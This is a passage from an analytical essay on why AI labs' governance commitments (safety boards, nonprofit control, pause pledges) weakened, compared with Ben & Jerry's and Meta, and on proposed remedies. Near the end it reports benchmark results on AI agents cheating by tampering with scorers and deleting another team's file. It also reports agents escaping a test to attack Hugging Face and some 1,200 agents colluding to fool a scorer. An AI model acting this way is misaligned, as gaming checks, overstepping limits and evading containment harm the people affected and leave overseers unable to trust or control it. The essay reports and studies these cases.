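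Under the Ben & Jerry's terms, the safety board could object to a wider range of decisions, but the parent would choose the lab's chief executive and might rewrite the rules on who could be a director. To protect the board, the contract would need to bar new eligibility rules as well as removals, and give board members their own right to sue, with the parent paying for their lawyers. It would also need to bind any later owner. If DeepMind's founders had won their nine-member board, Alphabet could have used the same gaps to undo it.

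The commercial stakes are very different, however, because Ben & Jerry's mission helps to sell ice cream. Fortune (2026) quotes an investor who told Reuters that the mission "is the brand equity", so Magnum risks damaging its own brand if it weakens the mission too much. An AI lab's customers would have much less reason to notice if its parent weakened protections against a catastrophe. Google also considered AI central to its business, whereas Unilever could let Ben & Jerry's go.

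AI development also moves much faster than the courts. The directors waited 21 months for the ruling on which of their claims could go ahead, but a safety board that needed a court to stop a release would usually need it to act within days. The board would be better off if the lab needed its written approval to release a model, because the parent would then have to go to court to override a refusal.

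## Why the commitments were hard to put into practice

Unilever and Meta signed stronger agreements than Google but still found ways to do much of what they wanted. The table compares their commitments with those of the AI companies.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who could change it | Who supplied the money | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2014: an independent board would oversee its AGI | Unknown, because the contract is secret | Probably Google | Google | The board apparently met once, and six years of talks about independence failed |
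| Google, 2018: no AI weapons | Nobody outside Google | Google | Google | Google deleted the ban in 2025 and signed a classified Pentagon deal in 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2019: a nonprofit controls the company | Its directors and the attorneys general | Its directors, unless the attorneys general objected | Microsoft and other investors | The board dismissed Altman in 2023, and staff and Microsoft got him back within five days |
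| OpenAI, 2019: profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Its directors and the attorneys general | OpenAI and its investors, unless the attorneys general objected | Microsoft and other investors | OpenAI replaced the cap with a 26% stake in 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Nobody outside Anthropic | Anthropic | Investors, including Google and Amazon | Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 |
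| Anthropic, 2023: a trust elects most directors | The company and large, long-term stockholders | The trust and stockholders, under partly secret terms | Investors, including Google and Amazon | No public conflict yet, but the trust now needs a committee's consent to fill its fourth seat |
| Meta, 2020: a board's rulings on posts are binding | Mainly the press and users | Meta writes the rules that the board applies | Meta, through a trust | Meta obeys the rulings but loosened its rules in 2025 without asking the board |
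| Unilever, 2000: an independent board protects Ben & Jerry's mission | Disputed; a judge dismissed most of the directors' claims | Both sides, though the owner added new rules for directors | Ice cream sales | The board had real influence for about 20 years, then lost most of its members |

Meta has the best record of keeping its promise, which applies to individual posts. There are seven possible explanations for why the broader promises were hard to keep, but none fits every case.

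### Vague missions

It is hard to accuse a company of breaking a promise if nobody can say what the promise requires. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Marquis (*AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, 2025) argues that companies can use goals this broad to justify almost any decision, including ones that endanger the public. A director of the invented lab could defend an early release by saying the model would help doctors, or a six-month delay by saying it would prevent accidents. Even when OpenAI put a number on its pledge of computing power, people were unsure whether its safety team would get 20% a year or 5%.

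But Anthropic's promise to pause was much clearer, and Anthropic dropped it anyway. Google also deleted its ban on weapons instead of quietly reinterpreting it. Clear wording doesn't make a company keep a promise, but it can force the company to abandon it publicly. Anthropic's policy change has a definite date, while people can still argue about whether OpenAI kept its computing pledge.

### Bargaining power after a sale

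DeepMind's founders could choose between two bidders in 2013. After the sale they could only threaten to resign, and they would have had to leave their code behind. Google could therefore discuss their independence for years without granting it.

Unilever also gained the stronger position when it bought Ben & Jerry's, yet the independent directors influenced its decisions for about two decades. Their contract specified how many seats they had and what they could veto. DeepMind's founders may also have had a good contract, but it doesn't seem to have produced a working board.

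This explanation doesn't apply to Anthropic, whose founders never sold control. They were still running the company when they gave up the promise to pause.

### Independence and information

DeepMind's ethics board learned about the lab's work from the founders it was supposed to oversee. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company that the Foundation is supposed to control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States. Managers of these companies are less likely to put profit first when the foundation's directors keep some distance from them. However, the companies also do well when the directors think of themselves as owners, and directors who meet a few times a year may not see themselves that way.

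DeepMind's health reviewers were independent and well informed. They asked in good time whether DeepMind could keep its promises if Alphabet ordered it to break them, but they had no power to protect those promises.

### Amoral drift

OpenAI's board did have power in 2023, and it lost anyway. The best-known theory of why companies abandon their social aims comes from Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They were answering the economist Milton Friedman, who thought companies should make money and leave ethical causes to individuals and governments. Their argument has five premises:

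1. Profit and harm are often inseparable. If a shop sells high-capacity magazines that killers use in mass shootings, its shareholders can't easily undo the damage by giving their dividends to a gun control campaign.
2. Many shareholders care about harm to other people, but they act on this only when they feel responsible for the decision.
3. A bidder who cares only about money can offer more than a careful company's shares are worth, because the company would earn more if it were careless.
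4. Each small shareholder knows that one person's decision to sell will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds. Nobody feels responsible, so everyone sells.
5. Nobody has a similar incentive to buy a careless company and reform it. The buyer would have to pay for the higher profits and then give them up.

Suppose a company can earn $100 million cleanly, or $150 million while causing $60 million of pollution. Society is $10 million better off if it stays clean. A bidder offers $120 million for the company and announces that shareholders who hold out will get a price that values it at only $110 million. Shareholders who expect the bid to succeed will sell to avoid the lower price. Those who expect it to fail will also sell, because they can buy their shares back at the old price and keep the difference. The bidder then switches the company to the polluting option and gains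 $30 million. A reformer who bought the polluting company for $150 million and cleaned it up would lose $50 million. Boards that want to avoid a takeover may therefore choose the polluting option themselves.

Hart and Zingales admit that this danger has shrunk, because Delaware's courts have made it very difficult to punish shareholders who hold out, and companies have defences that effectively force a bidder to win a vote first. They think some drift remains because many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. The second premise is also questionable. According to ProMarket's discussion of the paper, the drift depends on shareholders judging an action only by its consequences. Followers of Kant, who ask what would happen if everyone did the same, might refuse to sell.

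Hart and Zingales would rather let shareholders vote on such decisions, because a voter knows their vote matters only if it decides the result. In the example, shareholders would vote to stay clean if they gave a dollar of harm to strangers more than five-sixths the weight of a dollar of profit. The invented lab's shareholders could be much less generous and still vote to wait. Waiting would cost the lab $2 billion and spare outsiders $9 billion of harm, so a weight of just over 22% would be enough. With a close rival, waiting would cost the lab $6 billion, and the weight would have to exceed about 67%.

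Hart and Zingales are less conclusive about competition. If a company stays clean and loses its customers to a dirty rival, the rival may do more damage than the company would have done. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, and they leave the question open. Anthropic faced much the same question when it dropped its promise to pause, and decided that stopping alone made no sense.

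Takeovers can't explain what happened at the AI companies. A group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI in February 2025, but Altman dismissed the offer. No hostile bidder can gain control of Anthropic by buying shares, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. That majority also prevents the remedy Hart and Zingales prefer, since ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders in favour of more caution.

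### Staff, investors and suppliers

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of shareholders but overlooked the power of employees and computing suppliers. The companies gave shares to both groups and could not easily replace them. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want the company's value to rise, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by leaving.

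Startups pay people in shares because they don't have enough cash. Employees with ordinary salaries usually have a reason to prefer caution, since a failed gamble could cost them their jobs. But OpenAI's researchers could find new jobs immediately, and the price at which they could sell their shares had nearly tripled in about a year. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors considered valuing those shares at zero. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and computers, and Altman had once said OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

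OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had the power to defeat the board, but it is less clear that they did so for money. The chapter describes its account of their motives as speculation. Many employees may have signed the letter because they trusted Altman and the board had given them no reason to distrust him.

Employees can also push a company to put its principles before profit. In 2018, Google's staff made the company give up Project Maven and adopt its ban on weapons, although many of them owned Google shares. In 2026, Anthropic held out against the Pentagon although many of its employees stood to become rich when it went public. Staff can defeat a formal vote, but the side they take depends on their beliefs as well as their financial stake.

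### Outsiders' power to sue

The people a dangerous model might hurt usually can't make a company follow its mission. Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the required interests, and Marquis calls this remedy hollow because most of the harm falls on other people. Even with a contract and good lawyers, the Ben & Jerry's directors waited 21 months to learn that most of their claims could not go ahead. Musk sued OpenAI too late, so the jury never considered whether the company had broken its promises.

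The attorneys general of California and Delaware did much better, getting OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control without a trial because OpenAI knew they could sue. Other officials have sued AI companies on grounds that don't depend on the companies' missions. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to children modelled their consumer protection claims on New Mexico's case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

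These suits can make OpenAI pay for harm to its users, but only after the harm has happened, and they can't make it serve humanity. Outsiders have the least power before an AI company releases a model that could cause a catastrophe, which is when its mission matters most.

### Changing the terms

A company that controls the wording of its own promise can change the promise when it becomes inconvenient. Musk's xAI started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed xAI had given up this status by May 2024, the same year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

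The change attracted so little attention that Marquis, a professor of management at Cambridge, still described xAI as a PBC in July 2025. He cited its chatbot's recent praise of Hitler as evidence that the PBC form doesn't work. If the records are right, xAI was no longer a PBC by then, so the episode isn't evidence of how well PBC status restrains companies that keep it. It is also hard to blame the chatbot's behaviour on the change of status, since xAI's stated mission had only been to "understand the universe".

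xAI later merged with Musk's social network, X. By July 2026 the company behind its Grok models was called SpaceXAI, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, refer to it. Nobody who had relied on the original status seems to have had a chance to object.

Unilever's agreement was much harder to change, but this didn't protect the Ben & Jerry's board. The owner left the agreement unchanged and introduced a term limit that wasn't in it. Some freedom to change the terms is also useful. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy before anyone knew how to test for many of the dangers it covered, and a company that could never revise such a policy might have to keep safeguards that no longer worked.

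### Structure and conduct

Lévesque compared Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all three ultimately follow the market. Lévesque adds in the report's published summary (2026, *Coming Soon*) that unusual corporate structures can't withstand financial pressure and that stock market listings will weaken the companies' incentive to put the mission first.

In most of the record, the companies put profit first, but there are exceptions. Anthropic risked losing business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements with the Pentagon, even though a nonprofit controls OpenAI but not Google. The companies' structures therefore would not have predicted which of them refused. Anthropic's managers decided to refuse, and no public evidence connects their decision to the company's trust. The founders' beliefs may explain both the trust and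 the refusal.

Another reply to Lévesque is that successful restraint often leaves no public trace. Suppose a company's overseers raise 20 objections in a year. Managers accept 18 in private, and the other two become public when researchers resign. Outsiders would see two failures and no successes. But it is just as possible that managers rejected all 20 and only two became known. The nonprofit law expert Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish much. The possibility of hidden restraint is therefore a good reason to be less confident in Lévesque's conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the structures work.

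In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published an index in which seven experts graded nine AI companies on safety. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That Killed* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but that the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) adds that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with threats to humanity's survival. The same week, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

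Anthropic's first place in the index fits the idea that structure helps. But the index also gives credit for governance and published safety frameworks, so a company can score well partly because it has an unusual structure. A better test of whether the structure changes anything is something it doesn't directly affect, such as how the company's models behave.

The security startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray*, describes one in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The results for some of the models were:

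| Company | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Two of Google's own models are 54.8 percentage points apart on this measure, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are only 7.2 points apart. Google had the same owner and board when it built both of its models, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as their size or training. The ranking of each company's best model seems to support the idea that corporate structure matters, with the two companies that have special safety arrangements first, Google third, and the company that gave up its benefit status last. But Claude Opus 5 cheated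 more often than Gemini 4 Neon, although Anthropic has a trust and Google doesn't.

The figures are also uncertain. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Google's newest models were among the best in a different test, which measured whether attackers can hijack an agent with hidden instructions. Zico Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan, chairs the safety committee that oversees OpenAI, whose models came top. This is a potential conflict of interest, but nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

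A low cheating rate is also weak evidence of how a company makes decisions. In July, months before OpenAI's best result, a group of its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated also exchanged messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. A board might reasonably have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents, whatever their average score.

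### Proposed remedies

Marquis wants PBCs to write specific, measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents and publish audited reports on their progress. This would make breaches easier to spot. But Hart and Zingales doubt that any charter could describe every important decision in advance, and think courts might not uphold one that nobody could change. Anthropic's experience suggests a compromise. A company could name the circumstances in which it will pause, and revise them only with the consent of someone outside management and after publishing its reasons.

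Marquis also proposes a chief ethics officer who can halt a product. The officer would know much more than a part-time director, but would be easy to intimidate if the chief executive could fire them. They would be better protected if only an independent safety committee could appoint or dismiss them.

Separate boards would address the overlap at OpenAI. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't sit on the company's board, and four more would have to be off it to make a majority. They could still attend the company's meetings as observers, as Christiano does. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* goes further and suggests making every AI company a benefit corporation, perhaps with a purpose trust that controls its votes, like the one at the clothing company Patagonia. Anthropic already has part of this design. To complete it, the founders would have to hand their 50.1%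 of the vote to the trust, which would give the trustees a secure majority of the board. But a trust with all the votes could still lose to employees who threatened to leave, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023 despite having full control.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter therefore suggests changing what employees and investors stand to gain. A company could give staff more shares after three years if it met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. But it is hard to decide who should measure safety. Companies have linked executives' pay to environmental and social goals, and the chapter cites research showing that executives nearly always meet the targets. Some of the most serious dangers would also take more than three years to appear.

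Another of the chapter's ideas is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it keeps its social promises. Suppose the invented lab had sold $3 billion of these bonds and promised to complete its six months of testing. Releasing early would gain it $2 billion but force it to repay $3 billion, so it would wait. If it had a close rival, releasing early would gain it $6 billion, so it would need to have sold more than $6 billion of bonds to have a reason to wait. The bondholders would lose their money if the lab kept its promise, so buying the bonds would be much like donating. AI companies need far more money than donors have been willing to give.

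Giving outsiders a right to sue would help if they could use it quickly. It would work best if limited to a small group with no commercial interest, such as the members of a safety board, with the company paying for their lawyers. If any competitor could sue, some would do it just to slow a rival down. Lévesque points out that a stock market listing creates new ways to challenge a company, because shareholders can campaign for changes and securities law makes companies more accountable for what they tell investors. But securities law mainly punishes deception, and Anthropic has told investors fairly openly that it won't slow down alone, so they would find it hard to complain later that it hadn't slowed down.

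Regulation is the only one of these remedies that also binds a company's rivals, and competition is the reason labs most often give for weakening their promises. Governments have already delayed releases, which no board or trust has publicly done. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners because the US government asked for time to assess it, and that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These requests concerned national security, and officials may take less interest in other dangers. The same government also punished Anthropic for refusing to supply AI without limits, so it can also push companies toward risk.

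Another legal remedy is strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could discourage people from releasing open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

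The law professor Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, thinks good corporate governance can help for a while but that governments will have to take over responsibility for AI safety. Corporate governance and regulation can also work together. For example, a law could require every frontier lab to get written approval from a separate safety board before releasing a major model. A lab couldn't remove this requirement by rewriting its own rules, and its competitors would have to wait for approval too.
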